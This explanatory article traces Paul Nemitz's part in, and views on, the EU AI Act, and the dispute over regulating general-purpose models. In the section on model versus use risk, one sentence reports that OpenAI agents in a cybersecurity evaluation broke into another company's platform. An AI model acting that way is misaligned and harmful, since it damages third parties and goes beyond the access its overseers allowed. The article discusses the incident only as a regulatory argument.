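# Paul Nemitz on the EU AI Act and the regulation of general-purpose and generative AI

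## Paul Nemitz, the AI Act and how the law came about

Paul Nemitz is a German lawyer who worked for about 30 years at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. He believes that a democracy must govern artificial intelligence through binding laws with penalties, and that companies' own ethics codes cannot replace such laws. Much of what he has said on the subject since 2021 concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. He wanted it to cover the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, accused technology companies of lobbying to weaken it, and wants authorities to enforce it.

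### Career, and his part in the Act

Nemitz studied law in Hamburg and took a master's degree at George Washington University. In *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (2026), an interview with Justin Hendrix for the magazine Tech Policy Press, he said that at the Commission he had served in the private office of a Danish development commissioner and had for many years been a trial lawyer before the EU's Court of Justice.

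His reputation rests mostly on his later work in the Commission's justice department. He was its director for fundamental rights from 2011 to 2017, according to Medientage's profile *Paul Nemitz*. In that post he was the lead director for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on how companies and public bodies may use personal data. He also led the negotiations with the large internet companies on a code of conduct against hate speech. The code was voluntary, although he is now very critical of self-regulation.

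He became principal adviser in the same department in April 2017, according to the Boston Global Forum's profile *Paul Nemitz*. Marco Neumann, who hosted him on 8 February 2023 for Lotico's *Data Protection, Privacy and Responsible AI for a Digital Society* (2023), told the audience that Nemitz had become principal adviser for digital transition the week before. He seems to have taken on a wider brief within the justice department, since the Global Solutions Initiative's *Paul F. Nemitz* still places him there and gives his title as adviser "on the Digital Transition and Justice Policy".

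He retired in 2025, according to the Auschwitz Institute's *Paul Nemitz*, and is now a visiting professor at the College of Europe in Bruges, where he teaches a graduate seminar on the law of AI and data protection. The College of Europe's *Paul NEMITZ* lists him as a member of the media and internet policy committee of the board of the SPD, Germany's Social Democratic party, and the Auschwitz Institute names him as a board member or trustee of NOYB, a privacy campaign group in Vienna.

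Nemitz may have helped write the AI Act, but this is less clear than some introductions suggest. Alexandra Ebert, the host of MOSTLY AI's podcast *The end of AI ethics* (2022), called him "highly involved" in it, and he let the remark pass. Later in the conversation he described himself as the lead director for the GDPR, but claimed no similar role in the AI Act.

EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*, the Act's official entry in the EU's legal database, however, names the Commission's technology department, DG CNECT, as the leading service and Thierry Breton as the responsible commissioner. Gabriele Mazzini was the main drafter in that department. The European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini* credits him with having "designed and co-drafted" the proposal, and IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, calls him its chief architect.

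Nemitz's own accounts fit this. When Hendrix asked about his career, Nemitz mentioned the GDPR, the hate speech code and the Snowden inquiry (the Commission's follow-up to Edward Snowden's disclosures of American mass surveillance), but not the AI Act. The College of Europe's list of his policy files also omits it. He talks readily about his work on the GDPR, so modesty probably doesn't explain the omission.

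He may still have commented on drafts. Commission departments consult one another before a proposal goes to the commissioners, and the justice department had an obvious interest in a law about fundamental rights. But none of these records links him to a particular provision. His documented work on the text came after its adoption, when he wrote the commentary on Articles 78 and 99 to 101 for a German legal handbook published in 2024. Articles 99 to 101 deal with penalties, including the fines the Commission can impose on developers of general-purpose models.

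### Official, private citizen, retiree

Nemitz has explained proposals on the Commission's behalf and has also written in a private capacity, sometimes within one text. Only his official explanations are evidence of what the Commission thinks. The rest is evidence of his own views, though he may know the proposal well.

The clearest case is Verfassungsblog's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Used According to the Law* (28 March 2022), which he wrote with Eike Gräf. It ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are personal and not necessarily the Commission's. Yet according to a footnote, the section on the AI proposal adapts passages from the Commission's 2021 annual report on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so its description of the law is close to the official one. Later in the article, Nemitz and Gräf make a more adventurous argument of their own, that a public authority should sometimes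 not automate at all, for instance where the system would be so costly to change that a newly elected majority could not alter the policy built into it.

In his Lotico talk of February 2023, Nemitz combined the two roles. He explained the pending EU laws much as a Commission spokesman might, referring to "our commissioner Breton", and then complained about "very heavy lobbying activities on the AI Act" by the largest American technology companies.

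Nemitz was already blunt about companies as a serving official. By May 2026, after retiring, he was blunt about his former employer too, telling Hendrix that the current proposals to loosen EU digital rules were "largely not based on empirics". *AI and Democracy* (Nemitz, 2026), the slides for his Vienna lecture that March, lists him only as a visiting professor. When he defended the Act before 2025, he worked for the institution that had proposed it, while his criticism since retiring carries no official weight. This does not make the earlier statements less informed or the later ones less sincere. For statements made during 2025, the year alone does not show whether he was still an official.

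### How the EU makes a law

The Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, must then agree on the text. Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to its summary *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Nemitz told the Lotico audience that this gives every EU law a "double legitimacy", from the people and from the member states. His claim that democratic law should have the last word over technology companies relies on this legitimacy.

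Parliament and the Council first adopt their own positions, which can differ greatly from the Commission's draft. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a compromise in meetings called trilogues, and both Parliament and the Council must formally approve the result. Because the AI Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted when the proposal came out. National parliaments do not have to turn it into national law first.

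A regulation enters into force shortly after publication, but its duties can start to apply months or years later. The AI Act works this way, with different start dates for different duties.

### Risk levels, uses and models

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the Commission usually draws as a pyramid:

- Unacceptable risk, at the top, means a ban. One example is social scoring, where an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result.
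- High risk means strict requirements on testing, documentation, data quality and human oversight. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter falls here.
- Limited risk means a duty of openness. A chatbot has to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal risk, which covers most AI, brings no new duties. A spam filter is the usual example.

The top level has grown, and the European Commission's page *AI Act* now lists nine banned practices. The ninth is AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The high-risk level covers two kinds of AI, as Nemitz explained in the Lotico talk. The first is AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as aircraft. The second is AI used in listed sensitive fields, including policing, the courts and recruitment, where the product may have no safety rules but a mistake can damage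 someone's rights.

Nemitz did not think the requirements were onerous. A program must do what its maker announces, its maker must document how it was trained, and for high-risk systems the maker must keep monitoring it after sale, much as a drug company watches for side effects that the trials missed. He said "a reasonable engineer" would accept all these duties anyway. Mazzini, who led the drafting, has apparently become more doubtful. The European Parliament question *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* attributes to him the worry that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high". Both views can be true, because a duty may be sensible engineering practice while compliance is still expensive to prove to a regulator, especially for a small company.

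A system's risk level in the pyramid, and the duties that come with it, depend almost entirely on how the system is used. The same program for ranking documents by how well they match a description can be high-risk when a recruiter uses it to rank job applicants and minimal-risk when a cook uses it to search a recipe collection.

A duty attached to a model, by contrast, falls on the company that develops the model, whatever its customers later do with it. The Act calls this company the provider. A general-purpose AI model, in the Act's terms, is one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their products. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks", the Act's term for the large-scale risks such models pose. If a recruitment firm builds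 its CV sorter on another company's language model, the firm must meet the requirements for the sorter and the other company must meet those for the model.

The 2021 proposal contained only duties of the first kind, and Nemitz and Gräf described its high-risk category as a list of areas in which people use AI. A general chatbot is hard to fit into such a scheme because it has no particular use until somebody gives it one. In February 2023 Nemitz told the Lotico audience that people were asking whether the law covered "GPT-3", by which he evidently meant ChatGPT, and said he thought it was important that it did.

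### From proposal to enforcement

The main dates are these:

- April 2021: the Commission presented its proposal on the 21st, although EUR-Lex records the formal adoption under the 22nd.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the month.
- December 2022: the Council agreed its negotiating position on the 6th, as the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) records. That was only days after ChatGPT appeared, too soon for ministers to have drawn lessons from it.
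- June 2023: Parliament adopted its position on the 14th. Trilogue meetings took place in June, July, September and October, according to the European Parliament (2023).
- December 2023: the negotiators reached a political agreement.
- March to August 2024: Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August, the date that Maria Niestadt gives in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for Parliament's research service.
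- February 2025: the first eight bans took effect.
- August 2025: the duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on the 2nd.
- July 2026: a law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, received its signatures on the 8th, as EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shows. The Slovenian regulator, in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the 27th as its entry into force.
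- August 2026: on the 2nd the Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties, a year after they began to apply. Until then, as Joana Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), it could not investigate providers under these rules, order them to correct anything or fine them.

Nemitz had predicted in February 2023 that the institutions would adopt the law that year. They reached a political agreement in 2023 but did not hold the formal votes until some months into 2024. He was also "pretty sure" that the compromise would require machines to identify themselves to the people they talk to. The law includes that rule, which also started to apply on 2 August 2026.

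The 2026 amendments moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ninth ban starts on 2 December 2026. The delayed high-risk rules attach duties to uses of AI. The Commission's powers over model providers come from separate articles, which the delay does not directly affect, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during negotiations on the amendments. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the models, can therefore already act against the developer of a language model, while most of the requirements for a CV sorter built on it do not apply until December 2027.

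## Why Nemitz wants binding law, and what he says about lobbying

Nemitz decided that AI needed binding law well before the Commission proposed the AI Act. His fullest early statement is *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Nemitz, 2018), a paper in a Royal Society journal. Its core argument has four steps:

- A few digital companies hold several kinds of power at once, and AI will add to it.
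- Where a technology touches fundamental rights or the working of democracy, the rules for it need democratic legitimacy and enforcement.
- Ethics codes have neither.
- Such matters therefore need law.

### From corporate power to binding law

The companies he had in mind were Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. They have the money to buy start-ups and political influence. They run services that candidates need for their campaigns and that many citizens use for political news. They hold detailed profiles of individuals, and they lead in turning AI research into products, mostly out of public view. Many companies have had one of these advantages, but Nemitz claims that no group of companies has ever had them all together, and that anyone who looks only at, say, market share will therefore underestimate these companies.

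*The Human Imperative* (Nemitz and Pfeffer, 2023), which he wrote with the journalist Matthias Pfeffer, expands the list of sources of power to eight. The additions include lock-in, which makes it hard to leave a network that everyone else uses, and buying up or copying rivals.

ChatGPT was an awkward case for this part of the argument, because OpenAI was not one of the five. In his Lotico talk of February 2023, Nemitz answered that Microsoft had invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI and was combining OpenAI's technology with the search engine Bing. On this reading, OpenAI still needed an incumbent's money and customers. That was reasonable at the time, although OpenAI had built the product that the incumbents then had to catch up with.

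Nemitz links power to the need for law through what constitutional lawyers call the principle of essentiality. It requires parliament itself to legislate on any matter that is essential because it concerns people's fundamental rights or is important to the state. Lawyers mostly use the principle to stop governments from deciding such matters alone. One of Nemitz's examples is the English court ruling that gave Parliament a say over Brexit.

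Applying the principle to private companies is a bigger step than he acknowledges. A ministry uses public power when it makes rules, but a company with an ethics code does not claim to be legislating. His best reason for the step, given near the end of the paper, is that AI systems increasingly contain and carry out the rules people live by, so they should have to pass the tests that a law must pass. This is convincing for software that decides who gets a welfare payment, but much less so for a spam filter.

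However, Nemitz thought legislators should check whether an existing law already covers a problem before writing a new one. He thought the GDPR was enough wherever AI processes personal data, and he was optimistic about consumer and anti-discrimination law. But no law required machines to identify themselves in political debate, so he wanted a new one for that. The AI Act's rule on chatbots now goes further, since it also applies outside politics.

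Nemitz accepts that lawmakers can draw on ethics codes when deciding what a law should contain, and that companies are welcome to do more than the law requires. He objects to codes that replace law. He accused the large companies of financing work on AI ethics to delay legislation, which he called "a move of genius". By April 2023, he and Pfeffer had written that "self-regulation of the powerful is an illusion", citing the failure of companies' own ethics boards.

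He also distrusts the companies because of how they have behaved in court. When a Spanish man asked Google to remove search results about him, Google argued that running a search engine did not count as processing personal data. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2014. Nemitz reads the judgment as a warning to AI developers that they cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the algorithm.

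The tone of the 2018 paper probably put off some readers. The paper calls the five companies "frightful" and offers "Trump ruling by tweet" as the best example of how the internet helps populists. The trade publication SecurityWeek thought this last remark hurt his argument because it invited a charge of bias.

Nemitz and Pfeffer also claim some credit for the AI Act. Their foreword calls it "inspired by our work" and cites the 2018 paper. The Act does resemble the paper, which proposed impact assessments before an AI program reaches the public and suggested following its effects afterwards. The similarities are consistent with their claim but don't prove it, since Nemitz took the second idea from pharmaceutical law, where anyone drafting an AI law could have found it.

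### What he said about the draft Act

In January 2022, nine months after the Commission presented its proposal, Nemitz told MOSTLY AI's podcast that "the wishy-washy talk about self-regulation and ethics is over". He made an economic argument as well as the democratic one, saying that binding rules, unlike ethics codes, give competitors equal conditions.

Suppose two companies sell software for sorting CVs, and only one pays to test it for bias against women. Under a voluntary code, that company has higher costs than its rival and may lose customers as a result, whereas a law would require both to test. Nemitz thought European companies could even advertise being bound by such a law when selling abroad, by telling customers that the authorities at home check their products and punish violations.

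In his 2018 paper, though not in the interview, Nemitz says that binding law can suit dominant companies, because they are better placed to influence its content and can use it to hold back new entrants. The same rule can also cost a small company far more, relative to its income, than a large one. So although rules that bind every company are fairer than a code that only conscientious companies follow, they do not make competition equal.

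### His account of lobbying

Nemitz criticized corporate lobbying in 2022 and 2023. He told the Lotico audience that the largest American companies try to fit laws to their business models, so that ideally "they have to change nothing". On the podcast, he said one tactic is to ask for separate laws for each sector instead of a general one.

Nemitz also thinks that large technology companies buy goodwill among the people who should be checking on them. He named research institutes in Berlin, Oxford and at Harvard that had taken their money, and he complained about the companies' subsidies to the press. He argued that research which interests a company keeps attracting its money, while other research may not, though he did not accuse the professors of corruption. In the podcast he described a Facebook donation of about 7 million to a university in Munich, paid in stages under a contract that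 let Facebook stop at any time.

Nemitz's harshest charge was that the companies lie. He told MOSTLY AI that a "culture of lying in Silicon Valley" left parliaments without reliable information, so officials had to ask smaller competitors instead and hope for more truthful answers.

Some of his remedies are mild. He asked the companies to show restraint in their campaigning, and asked academics to disclose corporate money in all their publications. He said donors to universities should either endow a foundation and have no further involvement, or commit for ten years. He also suggested an ethics code obliging lobbyists to answer parliaments truthfully, but conceded that this too would probably need a law.

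The law he had in mind would impose "heavy sanctions" on companies that lie to parliament. He was still tentative about it in the podcast ("I'm starting to think that maybe"), but the English edition of the book has a chapter on a duty to tell the truth. His model is EU competition law, under which companies must give the Commission correct information. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for misleading it about the takeover of WhatsApp.

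Such a penalty would work for false statements of fact. But much lobbying consists of predictions, which are harder to punish because a wrong prediction is not necessarily a lie. Nemitz recalled lobbyists who warned that the GDPR would cost Europe around 6% of its GDP, though he never believed them.

### How well the evidence supports him

The best evidence that a company tried to fit the AI Act to its business comes from documents that TIME magazine obtained from the Commission under freedom of information rules and published in June 2023. They showed that in 2022 OpenAI had urged EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not classify them that way. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world's capitals and calling for AI regulation.

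This is close to what Nemitz described, but it does not show that OpenAI caused the result. Other companies wanted the same thing, and the argument had some merit given that the law sorted AI by its use.

There is also good evidence that industry had far more access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted meetings about AI. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that 66% of the meetings involving members of the European Parliament in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–22. The share was 86% for senior Commission officials. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day.

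Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), cites two other figures, which show that the industry can lobby on a large scale but do not measure its lobbying on the AI Act. The first is spending of more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions, a 2021 figure that is not specific to AI. The second is industry's share of meetings with the Commission, 192 of 271, but those meetings were about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

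Even the AI-specific percentages do not show what anyone asked for in the meetings, or whether the official had requested the meeting to learn how a system works. Businesses also differ on regulation. According to an opinion article in Euronews (2023), the European Digital SME Alliance, which has 45,000 business members, had advised Europe's leaders to regulate foundation models, the large general models whose regulation was then being negotiated.

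One of the most effective lobbyists was Mistral, a French start-up less than a year old. DataEthics.eu's *How the EU became world champion in democratic regulation of artificial intelligence* credits it with leading President Macron to oppose parts of the draft. Mistral had no vast store of personal profiles and no social network, but France had an interest in a successful AI company of its own. Nemitz's theory of accumulated power explains Google's access to commissioners quite well, but not Mistral's influence.

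His other charges are harder to confirm. The payments to universities are real, but Nemitz offered no study showing that they changed researchers' conclusions. He said only that he would be "very surprised" if they had no effect. His strongest example of lying, the WhatsApp case, concerns false information given to the Commission rather than to a parliament.

### The case for self-regulation

The case for self-regulation is stronger than Nemitz usually allows. A company can change its own rules in a week, while the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force, and ChatGPT was released in the meantime. Developers also know things that legislators don't, such as which tests reveal a dangerous ability in a new model. An early law may make bad rules hard to change, because legislators have to guess at the harms, and correcting a wrong guess means going through the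 whole legislative process again. A country that regulates alone may also handicap its own companies. DataEthics.eu reports that Macron preferred voluntary rules for foundation models, as in the United States and Britain, where Mistral's main competitors were based.

Nemitz had answered the complaint about speed in 2018. He argued that a well-drafted law does not mention particular technologies, so courts can apply it to new ones. He gave the example of software from Facebook researchers that maps a moving human body with 5,000 points. If it can recognise people from behind by their shape and movement, then body shape becomes personal data and the GDPR covers it without amendment. He also recalled that lobbyists had attacked drafts of the GDPR as both too vague and too rigid, and concluded that they wanted no law.

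This answer works well for a law built on general principles, as the GDPR largely is, but less well for the AI Act, which depends on a list of sensitive uses. Judges could not have read duties for the makers of general-purpose models into the 2021 proposal, so legislators had to add them.

Nemitz thinks acting too late is worse than acting too early. He told Hendrix in 2026 that if lawmakers wait for empirical proof of harm, "we have to wait for the catastrophe". In his view, a well-reasoned account of what a technology could do should be enough to justify acting. The catastrophe he fears is the end of democracy, which he thinks would be very hard to restore under modern surveillance.

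So the disagreement is largely about which mistakes can be undone. Parliament and the Council can amend a bad law, as they did with the AI Act in 2026, and Nemitz seems to be right about mass surveillance. The harm from CV-sorting software is easier to reverse, so waiting for evidence is less risky there. He is also not quite even-handed. He complains that the proposals to loosen EU digital rules lack an empirical basis, but he seems to want less evidence for making a rule than for removing one.

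### The hate speech code

Nemitz helped negotiate the voluntary 2016 code on hate speech, in which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the Commission that they would review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In the Commission's test rounds, the companies removed 28% of the reported posts in late 2016 and 71% in 2020, but the share fell to about 64% in 2022.

These results count against the view that self-regulation is an illusion. They also suggest that Bareis's claim that large technology companies took responsibility for hate speech only after regulation is too strong. But Germany passed a law in 2017 that threatened social networks with large fines for leaving illegal posts online, and the companies may have behaved better to avoid more such laws. The figures cannot separate this effect from that of self-regulation.

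Nemitz can partly reconcile the code with his principles. EU countries had already agreed in 2008 to criminalize serious forms of hate speech, so the code was about how quickly companies acted on existing law. He mentioned it to Hendrix as one of several codes that came before the Digital Services Act, which fits his view that voluntary rules can prepare for binding ones.

But under the code, company staff decided, often within a day, whether someone's words were illegal. Those decisions affect freedom of expression, a fundamental right, and no parliament had voted on the code. By his own principle of essentiality, it should have been a law from the start. The most likely explanation is that a code was available in 2016 and a law would have taken years, which is the same argument defenders of self-regulation make about AI.

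### OpenAI's change of tone

In the same 2026 interview, Nemitz suggested that OpenAI might be changing its position. He had read its paper on industrial policy for the "intelligence age" and noticed that it often mentioned democracy. He took this as a sign that technology companies were preparing for the time after Trump. It reminded him of 2019, when Mark Zuckerberg wrote in The Washington Post calling for internet regulation. Nemitz said Facebook later went back to fighting legislation, and he hoped this would not happen again.

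Frequent use of the word "democracy" is weak evidence of a change in policy, as the comparison with Zuckerberg implies. OpenAI had already called for regulation in 2023, but the documents in TIME showed it asking for lighter treatment of its own models. Nemitz's 2018 point about dominant companies suggests another motive, since a market leader may welcome a law it can help write. The amendments OpenAI requests the next time a legislature considers a draft law will be better evidence of its position than the paper.

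## Should the Act cover general-purpose models?

Nemitz answered this question on 8 February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when he told the Lotico audience, "I think it's important that it is covered." He did not distinguish between the chatbot and the model behind it, or say what duties the developer should have.

Nemitz based his view on two principles that he saw behind the whole Act. The first is that AI must obey the rules that bind a human doing the same task. A recruiter may not reject applicants for being women, so recruitment software may not do so either. The second is that people must always know whether they are dealing with a machine, in speech or in writing. He called this a matter of human dignity, because a machine that passes for a human can mislead people and weaken their control over their own lives. He also said of the Act generally that a reasonable engineer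 would accept its duties anyway.

These are good reasons to regulate chatbots, but they don't show that the developer of the underlying model needs duties of its own. Rules against discrimination apply to an activity such as hiring, and the disclosure duty applies to any product that talks to people. A government could accept both principles and still oppose regulating the models themselves, and three governments took roughly that position in autumn 2023.

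Nemitz would probably have disliked the three governments' proposal. In September 2023 the Boston Global Forum, promoting the book by Nemitz and Pfeffer, quoted him as saying, "We cannot leave AI to self-regulation and ethics alone." He was not responding to the governments' paper, which they circulated more than two months later.

### The dispute of autumn 2023

Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on the developers of all foundation models, as the negotiators called them. In October the Spanish government, which was chairing the Council, proposed three tiers instead. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), every foundation model would have to meet some transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones more. The third tier was for general-purpose systems used at scale. Google (2023) urged negotiators to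 reject that tier and warned against "hasty and substantive changes" made without proper evidence. It wanted to limit the rules on general-purpose AI to systems in high-risk applications.

The talks ran into trouble on 9 November, when some participants at a meeting of one of the Council's technical committees opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*.

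Nine days later, Italy, France and Germany, in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), set out an alternative. They argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. The Act should therefore regulate general-purpose systems, meaning products that people can apply to a task, and leave the models behind them to "mandatory self-regulation". This would work as follows:

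- Each developer would have to publish a model card, a fact sheet on what the model can do and where its limits lie. It might include the model's size, its intended use, the results of bias studies and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
- A public body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer's breaches to it, and the authority would publish suspected breaches.
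- There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, lawmakers could introduce penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

"Mandatory self-regulation" was to some extent a contradiction, because a company would have to publish a card but at first would face little consequence if it didn't. Still, it went further than the ethics codes Nemitz had attacked, since it included a required document, a public supervisor and a possible route to penalties.

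The governments were also defending the Commission's original design. DOT Europe, an industry group, quoted a Twitter post by Commissioner Margrethe Vestager saying that "we regulate the uses of AI".

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, supported the three governments with a more practical argument. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said that a model's provider cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications that others build on it. He also thought it was a mistake to sort models by size, because size does not measure risk.

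Wintergerst was right that a developer cannot know in advance that a hospital will use its model to rank nurses. But the developer can test for faults that matter in many uses, such as rating the same CV lower under a woman's name.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small companies, also wanted the Act to concentrate on applications. But it supported a short, clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, and its reason weakens the three governments' case. A company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model cannot meet the Act's requirements, or judge its own liability, unless the developer tells it what the model can do.

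The law professor Philipp Hacker argued for going further. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), he called the developer the "least-cost avoider", a term from the economics of law for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. A developer can fix a fault in its model once, while a thousand customers would each have to find and fix it separately. He cited a study that put the cost of compliance at roughly 1% of development costs, even for models somewhat below the most advanced.

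Parliament insisted on putting rules for foundation models in the Act itself. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that removing these models from the text and leaving them to a future AI body might unblock the talks. But this was "not the desired scenario", Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported.

The deal of 8 December contained binding duties in two tiers, both of which the three governments had opposed. Hacker told journalists at a Science Media Center briefing in January 2024 that their opposition had very probably failed (Science Media Center, 2024). This is true of the legal form, but the content of the duties was closer to what the governments wanted, at least for ordinary models.

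### One model and one recruitment tool

Suppose one company develops a large language model, and a smaller company uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications. Their main duties would have been these:

| Text | Model developer | Maker of the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None specific to models | High-risk requirements |
| Parliament's Article 28b, June 2023 | Reduce foreseeable risks, check data for bias, document and register the model | High-risk requirements, if the tool poses a significant risk |
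| Three-country paper, November 2023 | Publish a model card, with no penalties at first | High-risk requirements |
| Final Act, 2024 | Document the model, inform customers, respect copyright and summarise the training data; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce systemic risks | High-risk requirements |

Under the 2021 proposal, the smaller company would have had to vouch for the quality of a tool whose most important part came from somebody else. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) called the lack of rules for general-purpose AI "a significant hole" in the draft.

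Parliament's Article 28b would have imposed demanding duties on the developer of every foundation model, large or small. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, described the version that Parliament's committees agreed in May. The developer would have to show that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to examine its data sources for bias, ensure adequate performance and cybersecurity, and write instructions for companies building on the model. Developers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

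The final Act divides these duties between two tiers. Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give companies that build on the model the information they need,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law,
- publish a summary of the training content.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, again with an exception for open-source models.

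Article 51 presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (the values it learns) times the number of word fragments in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion fragments takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments takes about 3 × 10^25, which is above it.

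A developer whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold must notify the Commission under Article 52, though it may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such risks. In either case, Article 55 requires the developer of a designated model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

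Suppose the recruitment tool ranks women lower because the model picked up a bias from its training text. Under Article 28b, the model's developer should have looked for that bias before release. Under the final Act, the developer of an ordinary model must describe the model's data and limitations, but the smaller company is mainly responsible for finding and correcting the bias. The developer of one of the largest models may have to do more if the bias is widespread enough to count as a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

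For this kind of harm, the final Act is closer to the three governments' model card than to Article 28b. The main difference from the model card is that the Commission can fine a developer that fails to provide the documentation. Nemitz found that self-regulation lacked such penalties.

### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

In the recruitment example, the three governments are largely right. The bias harms nobody until an employer uses the tool, and the harm depends on how much the employer relies on the ranking. But the smaller company needs the developer's help to prevent the harm.

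Other dangers depend much less on the customer. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into another company's platform, so a model can cause harm before any customer has chosen a use for it. Even if testing an agent counts as a use, the user is then the developer, and a law meant to prevent such incidents still has to put duties on the developer.

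There is therefore a good case for both kinds of duty, and the final Act has both. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes the change from the 2021 proposal as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk.

The Act is weaker in how it identifies the dangerous models. Bitkom's objection that size does not measure risk has some force, since a small model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate. Hacker also disliked the threshold, but his complaint was that it caught too few models. In December 2023 he thought that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others were above it, and he wanted it lowered to 10^24 to include models such as GPT-3.5.

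Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act, defended the choice of computing power in the summer of 2024 as "the only somewhat clear criterion". In IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, he explained that computing power reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data. It is also practical, because a developer can estimate it before training starts but may discover a dangerous ability only by testing the finished model.

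### Mazzini's charge of haste

A year later, Mazzini was much more critical. In an interview with the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 12 September 2025, he said that "alarmism and time pressure" do not produce solid laws. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* gives his account. ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council was due to settle its position, and talk of an apocalypse followed. Lawmakers wanted a result before their terms ended in 2024, so they added a section on models to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate, more careful process. Mazzini now wants to stop the Act and undo what already applies, or else change it substantially.

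Nemitz's best evidence is the threshold between the two tiers. He told IESE Insight that negotiators had to decide "very quickly" how to separate them, and that President Biden's executive order on AI played a key role. Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023, less than six weeks before the deal. The negotiators borrowed its method of counting calculations but set their main threshold ten times lower.

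The decision to cover general-purpose AI at all was less hurried. OpenAI was already lobbying the Commission on the subject in 2022, before it released ChatGPT. The Council's position of December 2022 included provisions on general-purpose AI but left the details to a later Commission act. Parliament adopted Article 28b six months before the final deal. Mazzini's charge is convincing about the details of the model rules, but much less so about the decision to have them.

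Mazzini's other objections go well beyond the rules on models. After leaving the Commission, he told the investor Rhys Spence that the whole Act was perhaps too broad and should have had real exemptions for small companies (*The inside story of the EU's AI Act*). Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, agrees that the law is bad but doubts that the model rules are the main reason, because he sees big problems in its basic legal concepts too. Silicon Continent likewise points out that the high-risk categories, which were in the draft Mazzini led, predate ChatGPT.

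### Acting before the harm

The complaint about haste reflects a disagreement over how much lawmakers need to know before they act. Nemitz told Hendrix in May 2026 that "evidence-based" law can mean law based on the best available knowledge, including scientific theory, or law based only on what people have already observed. When he objects to waiting for proof of harm, he is objecting to the second meaning. Under the first, lawmakers may act if a possible harm is serious and scientific arguments support it.

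Nemitz uses civilian nuclear power as a precedent. Governments passed laws on its risks before the plants started operating and gave an international agency wide powers of inspection. But by then scientists had seen what radiation does to people, above all in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas in 2023 experts still disagreed about which abilities of an AI model were dangerous, or whether any were.

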